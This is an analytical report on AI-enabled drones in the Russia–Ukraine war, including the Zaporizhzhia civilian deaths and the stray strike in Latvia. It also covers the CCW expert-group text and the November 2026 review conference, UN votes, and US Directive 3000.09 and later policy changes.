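According to CSIS, autonomous navigation raises the success rate of drone strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%, so crews need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. The benefit is smaller for highly skilled pilots. Operators told CSIS that these pilots already succeed 30–50% of the time, so the software might only double their success rate.

The figures come from interviews, some with companies that sell these systems. "Success" means hitting any part of a tank or trench, not necessarily a weak point. The figures mostly concern steering towards a target that a person has already confirmed, so they are not evidence that software finds targets well and do not contradict the Ukrainian drone-maker Ihor Matviyuk's low estimate for automatic targeting.

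In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about 0.5% of the nearly two million it contracted for that year. David Axe's *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026) dates the large-scale use of AI to 2025 on short-range FPV drones and to 2026 on "middle-strike" drones, which attack supply routes up to about 240 kilometres behind the front. In August 2026 the defence ministry counted more than 70 systems with AI or computer vision in use and more than 200 companies making AI-powered drones, according to UNN's *More than 70 artificial intelligence systems help the Defense Forces strike targets*. The ministry wants to equip every drone at the front with such technology.

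The ministry also reported in September that AI-guided strikes had increased tenfold during the year, according to Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says*. In the ministry's trials, an FPV drone had to fly two kilometres, detect a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it. These totals don't show how many drones choose their own targets, because "AI-guided" also covers a drone that follows a truck its pilot has marked.

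### Documented use and makers' claims

Footage of a strike rarely shows whether the drone or its operator chose the target. BBC News' *Ukraine using AI drones to strike vital convoys supplying Russian troops* (2026) confirmed at least 14 drone attacks on supply vehicles from videos published in one week in May. An attack would look much the same on video whether the drone picked out the truck by itself or a pilot marked it. Ukrainian brigades use a drone called the Hornet against these convoys, and it can reportedly identify targets automatically. Its maker, Perennial Autonomy, would not discuss the piloting system, and the Ukrainian army did not answer questions about it, according to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*.

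Two better-known drones, the Saker Scout and Russia's Lancet, may well have attacked targets they selected themselves, but public evidence similarly does not establish it. The Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* lists the Saker Scout among the autonomous drones that Ukraine uses and describes it as able to locate and strike infantry and 47 preset categories of military equipment, but identifies no strike in which a Saker Scout chose the target. According to the same article, Russia is thought to use the Lancet for autonomous strikes, though the degree of human involvement is unclear.

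Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, says that in mid-2024 ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Chasiv Yar, cut their communications and attacked whatever they found. They killed two Russian soldiers, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026). *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), also in Small Wars Journal, notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the test. Tom's Hardware quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying that nobody could see the drones' video, so any confirmation of the deaths must have come from another source.

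Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defence minister for the first half of 2026, was better placed to know about such a programme. After his dismissal, he told Andrew Kramer, in *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says* (2026), that Ukraine had tested a drone that chooses targets without any radio connection. The tests included strikes in Russian-occupied Crimea, but the drone has not been mass-produced. However, Fedorov also named this weapon among the technologies he might work on in the private sector.

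Most claims about Russian drones come from Ukrainian officials who have examined captured ones. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* describes two models, the V2U and the MS001, that carry Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a small computer sold for robotics. Ukrainian intelligence says the computer lets the V2U navigate and select targets by itself. The hardware alone can't prove this, because the same computer could run software that only navigates. The July attack drew so much attention because investigators also reported what was in the software.

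### The deaths in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian attack drone called a Molniya exploded near a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. Ukrainian military officials, drone experts and forensic investigators examined the wreckage of this and other Molniyas, and The New York Times published their findings on 24 August. *NYT* (2026), from the Russian exile outlet Meduza, sets out the evidence.

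The drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The one that killed the three civilians was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. This strongly suggests that nobody was piloting them, but a drone flying to stored coordinates would not transmit either. An unencrypted Jetson Orin computer held more important evidence: images of the terrain, which the drone could use to stay on course, and code that the experts said showed which kinds of object it had been trained to recognise and attack.

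This is good but not conclusive evidence that software selected the final target. The investigators were all on one side of the war. Ukrainian officials showed the newspaper's reporters two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were Jetson Orins, but the article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the civilians. Accounts also differ on where the readable computer came from. Meduza reports that it came from the drone that struck the city, while The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* refers to computers found in the wreckage of other drones.

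ČT24's *Ruský dron řízený AI zabil tři civilisty* quotes Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, as saying that the use of autonomous AI in this attack "would be" the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system causing civilian casualties. The Insider's version of her statement leaves out the conditional.

"Fully autonomous" also overstates what the machine did. According to The Insider, operators sent the drone to a particular petrol station, where it searched by itself for a target, probably propane tanks. International Business Times says they sent it only to the general vicinity. If people chose the station, the software was arguably choosing an aim point within a target they had already selected, so the drone may not meet the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon. The ICRC's definition fits better, since a match with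 a stored profile triggered the attack.

The drone failed to get around a building near the station and exploded there before reaching the tanks. The immediate cause was probably a flying error, which a human pilot could also have made. But a pilot with a working camera feed might have seen the people and turned away, which nobody could do with this drone. Better software would not necessarily have saved anyone. ČT24 reports that the drone had been trained to recognise civilian objects, including fuel tanks and petrol stations, and a direct hit on propane tanks could have killed more people.

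The next case may be harder to prove. Ukrainian companies already encrypt their onboard software so that Russia cannot copy it from captured drones, and Russia could do the same. Without radio traffic to intercept or code they could read, investigators would have little evidence except that the drone carried a camera and a computer but no antenna.

### The oil depot in Latvia

On 7 May 2026 two Ukrainian drones entered Latvia from Russian airspace and hit an oil storage site in Rēzekne, 40 kilometres from the border. They damaged four empty tanks and injured nobody, according to *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation* (Linus Höller, 2026). Three days later Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, confirmed that the drones were Ukrainian and said that Russian electronic warfare had deliberately diverted them from targets in Russia.

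Modris Kairišs, who heads the Latvian armed forces' centre for unmanned systems, suggested that AI played a part. He noted that both drones had struck the same place. He said that long-range drones can look for targets that people have programmed into them, and that the Latvian tanks resemble targets in Russia. European Pravda's *Latvia suggests AI component may have caused stray Ukrainian drones to hit* (2026) reports that this was one of several possible explanations and had no official confirmation. Western officials also described it to the Financial Times as a theory that the Latvian military had discussed.

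The idea that the drones' software steered them into the tanks remains conjecture, although it is reasonable. It fits Sybiha's account, because jamming could have brought the drones to Latvia first. It would also explain why drones bound for Russia hit an oil depot, which would otherwise be quite a coincidence. But two drones that flew the same route and received the same false position signals might crash in the same place even if their software recognised nothing. Investigators would need the drones' software or flight records to settle the matter, and Latvia has published neither.

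If Kairišs is right, the incident shows a weakness in limiting autonomous weapons to a set area, one of the main alternatives to live human control. A drone can stay inside that area only while it can determine its position correctly, and an enemy that jams its radio link may also feed it a false position. An oil tank in Latvia can match the same target profile as one in Russia. Commanders could reduce the risk by using navigation that does not depend on satellites and programming the drone to ditch somewhere harmless if its position becomes uncertain.

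The incident mattered to NATO whatever its cause, because a friendly country's weapons had struck a member's territory. Within hours Russia accused Ukraine of using Latvian airspace to attack St Petersburg, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Military Accuses Ukraine of Launching Drone Attacks From Latvian Airspace* (2026). Latvia's foreign minister, Baiba Braže, rejected such claims and saw no need to invoke Article 4 of the NATO treaty, under which members consult about threats.

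The Latvian defence minister resigned after the prime minister withdrew her support, and Latvia and Lithuania asked NATO for stronger air defences. Latvian officials had at first said they did not shoot the drones down because they could not guarantee the safety of people and buildings below. A month later, NATO fighters shot down a drone over Latvia for the first time (Yuliia Zavadska, *NATO Fighters Shoot Down Drone Over Latvia Amid Air Alert*, 2026).

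### Ukraine's policy

Officially, Ukraine does not field weapons that select and engage targets without human involvement. Small Wars Journal reports that Ukraine also prohibits the use of AI in the final stage of intercepting a target. Taken literally, that would rule out terminal guidance, which the defence ministry openly promotes, so the rule presumably means that software may not make the final choice of target. Its exact scope is hard to establish because, as CSIS found in 2025, no Ukrainian law or policy defined "autonomy" or "autonomous weapons system", and Ukrainians often used "autonomous" for any drone without a crew.

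The people who build and use the drones mostly say that humans remain involved in attacks. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa reports that Ukrainian developers working with Brave1, the state-backed defence technology platform, insist that machines will not run entire missions. Wild Hornets, which makes interceptor drones, says that people will make the final decision on what to strike. An American officer working on NATO's planned surveillance network along its eastern border said that both Ukraine and Russia still relied on human operators.

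Fedorov wanted to go much further. As minister, he told Kramer in *Enter the killer robots* that autonomous weapons were "the new nuclear weapons" and argued that countries with them would be protected. His aides said that the technology focused mostly on identifying military equipment, not soldiers. By August, after his departure, the ministry was describing drones that detect "enemy equipment and personnel" by themselves. An autonomous anti-personnel weapon would need this ability, but a drone that can detect a soldier does not necessarily decide whether to attack.

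The Crimean tests are the hardest part of this record to reconcile with official policy. Fedorov's account contradicts the claim that Ukraine does not field such weapons, unless a trial strike in a war zone does not count as fielding them.

Ukraine has nevertheless not ruled out new law. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua lists it among the states that supported or would accept a binding protocol at the UN conference in November 2026, which ended without a mandate to negotiate one. Supporting a protocol is different from being willing to accept one, and much would depend on the text. Ukraine could probably accept a rule that a person must choose each target before the drone loses contact, since most of its drones already seem to work that way. A rule that a person must be able to stop every attack until impact would outlaw many of the drones it now flies.

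### What allies gain from the battlefield data

Ukraine also has a library of more than five million annotated videos from surveillance and strike drones, and its allies cannot easily produce such a collection themselves. In spring 2026 the defence ministry began letting companies from allied countries train AI models on these videos through a programme called Avengers AI Labs. Ukraine receives the models in return, according to Kramer. About 20 companies had expressed interest by May.

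On 24 August Britain became the first foreign government to gain access to the data, under an agreement signed by Prime Minister Andy Burnham. Britain can train its military AI on the data and will give Ukraine access to British AI research and industry (War on the Rocks, 2026). The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026) describes the purpose as developing AI drone swarms.

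Such footage shows real vehicles under camouflage, in bad weather and among decoys, the conditions in which recognition software most often fails. It also goes out of date quickly. CSIS found that developers have to keep retraining their models as the enemy changes its methods of deception, so continuing access to new footage is probably worth more to an ally than a single large delivery.

However, the data may not apply well to other places. Much of it presumably comes from the "kill zone", the strip along the front where drones threaten anyone who moves and there is little ordinary traffic. This matters for a drone searching a road, as in the earlier example, so Britain would need to run separate tests on a model trained on this footage before using it near, say, an Estonian town.

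The library also includes videos of people running or hiding as a drone closes in. Developers could use them to build target profiles of people, which many supporters of new law most want to prohibit. The same videos might help software recognise a surrendering soldier, but only if enough of them show surrender and somebody has labelled it correctly.

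## The Geneva talks and the decision of November 2026

Diplomats in Geneva spent three years drafting a few pages on autonomous weapons, while engineers in Ukraine and Russia were fitting recognition software to cheap drones. The diplomats finished in September 2026. In November, the parties to the CCW had to decide whether to negotiate a treaty based on that text. They gave themselves two more years to develop an "instrument" and left open whether it would be legally binding.

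### The expert group and the consensus rule

The Group of Governmental Experts is open to all 128 parties to the convention. Observers, including the ICRC, campaign groups and states outside the convention, can speak but cannot take part in decisions. In 2023 the parties asked the group to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The instrument could be a binding protocol or a political declaration, which let delegates work on its contents before agreeing on its legal force. The group met for ten days a year from 2024 to 2026. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised a "rolling text" of the elements between sessions.

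Consensus means that a decision passes only if no party objects. Any single country can therefore block an agreement, as CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* points out, and any agreement that passes is likely to be weak enough for every party to accept. A new protocol would bind only the states that joined it, so a state could stay out without a veto, but the consensus rule also lets it prevent the other 127 from adopting a protocol under the convention.

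It also gives a state leverage over procedure. On the first day of the final session, Russia accepted the rules of procedure only on condition that campaign groups and regional organisations did not "politicise" the work or accuse states of anything. Its delegate said the decision would otherwise be null and void, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-generated transcript.

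Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW, as other governments did to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither of those treaties. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records that Singapore told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that binding rules would hardly be effective without the states with significant capabilities in these weapons. Even South Africa, which wanted treaty negotiations, warned against moving them elsewhere. These are good reasons to keep the major powers in the talks, but doing so also lets the least willing of them determine how quickly the talks progress.

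### The rolling text, part by part

Three versions of the five-part text show how it changed. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, was the starting point for the final year of talks. On 5 June 2026, In den Bosch issued a revision, and in July put it into a draft report. The group officially adopted its final report on 4 September. That afternoon, In den Bosch had proposed that delegates "stop the clock", and the meeting ended in the early hours of the next day.

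| Provision | 18 December 2025 | 5 June 2026 | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|
| A definition of these weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A need for human judgement and control | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A duty not to make or acquire weapons that cannot be used lawfully | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ethical considerations | Yes | Yes | No |
| A fresh legal review after major modifications | Yes | Yes | No |
| Predictability, reliability and traceability | No | Yes | No |

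#### Definition

The December text described a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. The definition covered a weapon even if a person had set the parameters of its targets or its users damaged only objects. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that several observers disliked the return of "identify" because they feared it would narrow the definition.

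By the final session, the main dispute was about an exclusion for weapons that attack a target, or group of targets, that people have already chosen. Germany gave fire-and-forget weapons as an example. In den Bosch suggested the phrase "specific group of targets", but the ICRC, Panama, Colombia and Bangladesh wanted "group of specific targets", according to the United Nations transcript. Bangladesh explained that the first phrase might let a person choose a category and leave the software to find the individual targets, while the second would require a person to have determined each one.

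Ireland was more concerned that an operator's assessment goes out of date during a long flight, and supported Brazilian wording that would have tied the exclusion to the time and circumstances of the attack.

Delegates also argued about the word "lethal". South Korea proposed adding "with lethal force" to the opening sentence. Panama objected that the law of war protects civilians from injury as well as death, and also protects civilian objects. The United States wanted to replace the phrase "functionally integrated", and Germany and New Zealand were willing to change it.

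In den Bosch kept the phrase "specific group of targets" and read an interpretation into the record on 4 September. According to the United Nations transcript, the phrase means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation. If they choose only a category and the machine decides which objects belong to it, the weapon still falls within the definition.

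This is almost the same line as in the Pentagon's directive, and it leaves the same doubt about a formation that has scattered.

In den Bosch also recorded that the definition depends on what a weapon can do, and that the group had not adopted proposals to base it on the weapon's purpose or primary function. This should make it harder for a government to exempt a drone by calling its autonomous mode a backup. However, this interpretation is the chair's statement, and the definition is only a "working characterization" that later talks can change.

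#### Applicable law and prohibitions

The second part restated that the law of war applies whatever technology a weapon uses, and that it places obligations on states and people, not on machines. The third part of the December text prohibited the use of autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or cannot otherwise comply with the law of war. It separately banned weapons whose effects people could not anticipate and limit in the circumstances of their use, and it also banned attacks on civilians.

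States also had to refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that could not be used lawfully, except in small numbers for training and for developing countermeasures. In den Bosch said that this exception came from the treaty on cluster munitions. Acheson reports that some observers called it a loophole, and that one noted that the drafters had left out that treaty's reporting and transparency duties.

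On 3 September, In den Bosch deleted the whole paragraph on manufacture. According to that day's United Nations transcript, some delegations would not accept "shall", which sounded like treaty language, while "should" might have weakened states' existing duties. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion but didn't block the report over it.

The ban on weapons with unpredictable effects also disappeared. Brazil complained that the final version did not recognise a prohibition that already exists in the law of war, and the ICRC also regretted the loss. France and Spain were more positive, because the report kept the two-tier approach of banning some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest. Both views are reasonable, since the two tiers remain but the ban tier now adds very little to the existing rule against weapons that cannot be used lawfully.

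In a working paper for the final session, ICRC (2026) recommended a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly and a rule limiting other autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. The final report contains no ban on anti-personnel systems, so it places no special limit on target profiles that describe soldiers.

#### Human judgement and control

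The phrase "meaningful human control" does not appear in the December text, which required "context-appropriate human judgement and control". One side event at the final session, as UNODA (2026) lists it, even had "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title. The December text was fairly concrete about what such control involved:

- a responsible chain of command, with a person assessing the legal obligations
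- limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks
- no significant change to the mission by the weapon itself without human intervention
- a way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a mechanism that makes it destroy or disable itself
- a defined perimeter, and military objects only.

These are close to the conditions that Article 36 proposed, and none requires a person to approve each target. A drone that selected which tank to attack could have met them all if its crew had set tight enough limits.

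The final report retains the principle that control and human judgement are necessary to comply with the law in armed conflict. As Italy described it, people may exercise them directly or indirectly, so a commander could do so by setting limits before launch. Norway said that the report lists only some of the relevant measures. The report dropped one of these, human authorisation of "material modifications" to a weapon's mission and targets. That is a serious gap for a drone that loses its radio link, because it is then most likely to need a new plan and will struggle to get one from a person.

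The surviving measures may be weaker than they look. Before the report was adopted, Türkiye stated for the record that references to control create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control of a weapon. It added that "must" in the text expresses only obligations each state already has.

#### Measures across a weapon's life

The fourth part of the December text covered legal reviews, realistic testing, training, and steps to reduce biased data and automation bias. Observers complained to In den Bosch that the text presented reviews, testing and training as recommendations when they should be obligations.

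Most of the disagreement here was over four words: predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Brazil said after the final session that all earlier versions had mentioned reliability, predictability and traceability, but the December text did not. Observers asked in January for the words to be restored, and the June version included them, but they were removed again in the last days. In den Bosch had acknowledged on 3 September that some delegations did not regard terms in the paragraph on understanding these weapons as agreed language in the law of war, which was probably a reference to the same words.

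The final report still requires that people can understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect. That seems hard to do with an unpredictable weapon, so a future negotiator could argue that the report still implies a requirement for predictability. A duty to review weapons again after modification was dropped, although recognition software changes constantly. The United States said that the group had simply needed more time to agree when and how to conduct such reviews.

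#### Accountability

Under both the December text and the final report, responsibility cannot pass to a machine. In the December text, states were also asked to provide interfaces that operators can understand, proper instructions and effective ways to investigate incidents. Later, In den Bosch trimmed this part to avoid interfering in states' "internal matters". France listed how to implement accountability in practice among the subjects still to discuss.

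The loss of traceability, the ability to reconstruct what a weapon did and why, also weakens accountability. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia learned as much as they did because they could read an unencrypted computer. Without a rule on traceability, nothing in the report would discourage a state from fielding drones that leave no record investigators can read.

#### Who weakened the text

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. It also says that the report no longer refers to design and development, and now covers only the law of war instead of all international law. Austria blamed "a few delegations" for late changes but did not name them. Much of the bargaining took place in informal meetings, so the public record rarely shows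 which government removed which word.

The United States welcomed the result, and its delegate praised the definition and the paragraphs on human judgement as major advances. The earlier American objections to the stronger draft of 3 September were not a common NATO position. Canada and France had been ready to accept that draft as it stood, and Britain had welcomed its balance.

### Rival proposals for the next step

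In 2023 the United States and several allies, including Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea, submitted draft articles to the group. The articles based their prohibitions and other measures on the existing law of war. States would not use autonomous weapons that could never comply with that law, and would take precautions with the rest, such as limiting what they could target and where and how long they could operate. The 2026 report is closer to this approach than to the new restrictions that treaty supporters wanted.

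The supporters organised around the rolling text instead. In September 2025 Brazil read out a statement for 42 states that called the text a "sufficient basis for negotiations" and said they were ready to begin, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 such states by August 2026. Human Rights Watch counted 76 after the September session, 70 of them parties to the convention. Those 70 make up 55% of the convention's members, but the convention does not hold votes, so a majority is not enough to carry a decision.

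At the September session Brazil spoke again, this time for 47 states, in a statement coordinated with Norway and Ireland. Algeria made a similar call on behalf of the African parties. Belgium, France, Germany and Singapore then circulated a paper on possible next steps, one of which was simply to continue the discussions. Brazil and Ireland rejected that option. Panama suggested that if the group was only going to repeat itself, it should meet for no more than five days. The ICRC's representative said repeatedly that the old mandate was finished.

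The United States asked for a multi-year mandate, with more sessions and with subgroups for legal and technical questions. In early October it proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding instrument, while the ICRC and campaigners wanted the work done in one year, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. Russia was content for the group to remain a discussion forum. It saw no convincing case for new restrictions and thought each state should decide how to exercise human control.

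Before the November conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that it open treaty negotiations. Belgium was the only NATO member among them, but support within the alliance was wider. Norway had also asked for a negotiating mandate in September, and France said it could accept one.

### The Review Conference

The parties to the CCW hold a review conference roughly every five years. The seventh opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and ended several hours late, early on Saturday 21 November.

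The November 2026 decision gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The group can also recommend the instrument's legal form, including a binding protocol, according to Anews. The two-year period is much closer to what the ICRC and campaigners wanted than to the five years the United States wanted. Treaty supporters failed to get a commitment to a treaty, but one remains possible despite US efforts to rule it out.

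The conference's Swiss president told reporters that some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate". Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which relies on the Swiss broadcaster RTS, gives the replacement as "develop", while English-language reports give it as "elaborate". The change may matter less than it seems, because a committee that the UN General Assembly set up in 2019 "to elaborate" a convention on cybercrime produced a binding treaty. However, that committee was told from the start to write a convention, and the expert group has no such instruction.

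The next decision will also require consensus. If the group recommends a protocol in 2028, any party can block it, as in 2026. Panama has pointed to Article 8 of the convention as another option. It lets a majority of parties call a conference on a new protocol, although that conference would probably face the same demand for consensus.

About 100 countries supported binding rules, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to the Reuters report in The News International, *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). It attributes the weakened outcome to Russia's opposition in particular, and advocacy groups also complained mainly about Russia. None of this establishes who objected to the word "negotiate". Israel's role is especially hard to judge because in September its delegate had said only that Israel was ready to continue constructive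 discussions and that the group's report did not prejudge the nature of any outcome.

The conference also failed to review how well parties were implementing the convention, because states disagreed over procedure. Excélsior had reported beforehand that Russia was fighting over procedure to stop the European Union from denouncing the war in Ukraine at the conference. That dispute may well be why the review did not happen, though Anews does not say who was responsible.

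### Reactions

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was still open. She also acknowledged that the mandate fell short of Secretary-General António Guterres's goal of a binding agreement negotiated and even concluded by the end of 2026, according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026). She described the failure to review the convention's implementation as "very unfortunate" at a time of increasing conflict.

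The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Stop Killer Robots called the mandate they did agree to "watered-down". Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International said states were "pushing the can down the road for two more years", and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute said the states had decided it was enough to talk for a 14th year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). A diplomat from a country that favours new law told Reuters that the result was disappointing but could have been much worse.

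Tegmark's criticism is a little too harsh, because the previous mandate was for elements of a possible instrument and the new one is for the instrument itself. But the campaigners are right that delay is harmful. Ukraine's short-range drones have used AI on a large scale only since 2025, so two years is a long time for this technology.

### The General Assembly vote

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, and its resolutions on this subject do not bind states. Its resolution of 1 December 2025, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, asked the parties to the CCW to complete the elements of an instrument with a view to future negotiations.

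The latest vote was on 29 October 2026 in the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament. A resolution urging states to negotiate rules on autonomous weapons passed by 163 votes to five, with nine abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against. A similar text received 156 votes there a year earlier, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025).

The United States was therefore the only NATO member to vote against. Excélsior names three of the nine abstainers (Iran, China and Saudi Arabia), so at most six of the other 31 allies abstained. The rest voted in favour or did not vote.

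An ally could vote for the resolution in New York and still prefer a political declaration to a treaty, so the total overstates support for a treaty. Of the 163 states that voted in favour, only about 100 supported binding rules in Geneva three weeks later, and 76 states had said by September that they were ready to negotiate from the group's text.

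## The United States

The United States was the only NATO member to vote against the General Assembly's resolution in October 2026, though it has had a written policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, since 2012. US policy does not prohibit the armed forces from developing or using lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. The directive also does not require a person to approve every shot, though news reports often describe it as either a ban or such a requirement.

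### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons from design to use in combat. It excludes mines, cyber tools, unarmed aircraft and munitions that an operator guides by hand.

Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires designers to build weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. A 2018 US government white paper says "appropriate" has no fixed meaning because the right level varies between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of a single weapon. According to the Congressional Research Service, human judgment concerns decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not require manual control. A drone that picks its own targets can therefore meet the requirement if a commander studies an area and decides to release it there.

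The Department of Defense's current directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires a weapon to complete its attacks within the time and area that its users intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further instructions from an operator. A jammed drone cannot receive instructions, so it would have to stop when it reached those limits, but it could keep searching until then. The directive also requires controls that operators can readily understand and clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

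The directive does not seem to require that people be able to override a weapon when necessary, although Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani interpret it that way in the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). The directive treats weapons whose operators can step in and end an attack as one kind of autonomous weapon, a distinction that would be pointless if every weapon had to allow this. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which the directive incorporates, call for the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways, but they do not specify that this must be possible during an attack.

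### Senior reviews, exemptions and the waiver

Most autonomous weapons that search for targets need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second.

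| What officials must verify | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design gives commanders and operators what they need to exercise it | Demonstrations show that the controls, training and doctrine let them exercise it |
| Reliability | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy action | Tests have assessed the weapon in such conditions, and engineers can reprogram it quickly |
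| Risk of harm to others | The design and planned use account for risks to anything that is not a target | Someone is monitoring for changes in surroundings, data or use that could cause failures |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

An approved weapon must go through both reviews again if its software, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change beyond what the officials approved. For example, a drone approved for hunting tanks in a desert would probably need new approval before it searched a town for trucks.

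Many weapons are exempt from the senior reviews, though not from the directive's other rules. A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt if it has no mode meant to let it choose targets itself. Supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles and ships, or deployed drones are also exempt if they select only objects as targets. So are weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects. None of these exemptions covers a weapon that selects people to attack.

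The brigade's drone from the earlier example would be semi-autonomous, and therefore exempt, if it could attack only with an operator's approval. But its software can also run a countdown that ends in an attack unless someone presses stop, so the drone needs both reviews even if the brigade never uses the countdown.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews in cases of "urgent military need". Human Rights Watch (2023) called this a significant loophole. The human judgment test, the testing requirements and the legal review still apply, but the waiver removes the officials outside the service requesting the weapon who would check that work. Under the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, published by AGORA, the Pentagon must tell Congress about any waiver within 30 days and explain its reasons, but it may put details in a classified annex.

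Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the reviews work. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed a review, and the department told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on the process for any particular weapon. Congress now receives an annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, but as of March 2026 senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing any.

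### The targeting doctrine and official assurances

The directive covers weapons, while joint targeting doctrine sets out how American forces decide what to attack. The Pentagon revised the doctrine in April 2026 but did not publish the unclassified revision. Bloomberg reviewed the revision and reported on it in June, in an article that NDTV carried.

A new chapter on the future of targeting describes current practice as "human in the loop", meaning that people initiate actions. It foresees a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future wars and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

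These passages are a forecast, and nothing in Bloomberg's account suggests that they authorise a weapon or override the directive. But officers learn from doctrine and plan around it, so a forecast there probably matters more than one in a speech. The doctrine also warns against over-reliance on AI without human oversight and holds commanders responsible for following the law of war, whatever tools they use. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI but does not provide them. The revision expanded the material on reducing civilian harm, though it is unclear whether the war with Iran, including the strike on the school in Minab, influenced it.

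A Pentagon official, asked about the new text, told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, an official made the bolder claim that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities".

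The statement to NOTUS is wrong about the directive, which sets out how to get approval for weapons that need no further input from an operator. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) states explicitly that the requirement for human judgment does not mean that a human must be in the loop.

The statement to Bloomberg is harder to refute because "critical operational decisions" could mean the decision to activate a weapon rather than the choice of each target. A Patriot battery in automatic mode selects targets, but the official might not count its software as AI. The official was also describing current practice, while the doctrine's chapter is about the future. Neither document promises that an American will approve every strike, so allied governments cannot rely on these assurances for that.

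### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security. It gave Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth 90 days to issue an updated Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews of the directive. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the memorandum also reversed several oversight requirements from the Biden administration.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) tells the armed forces and intelligence agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI. It also requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. The memorandum never mentions human judgment, and it mentions human oversight only to criticize America's competitors for neglecting it.

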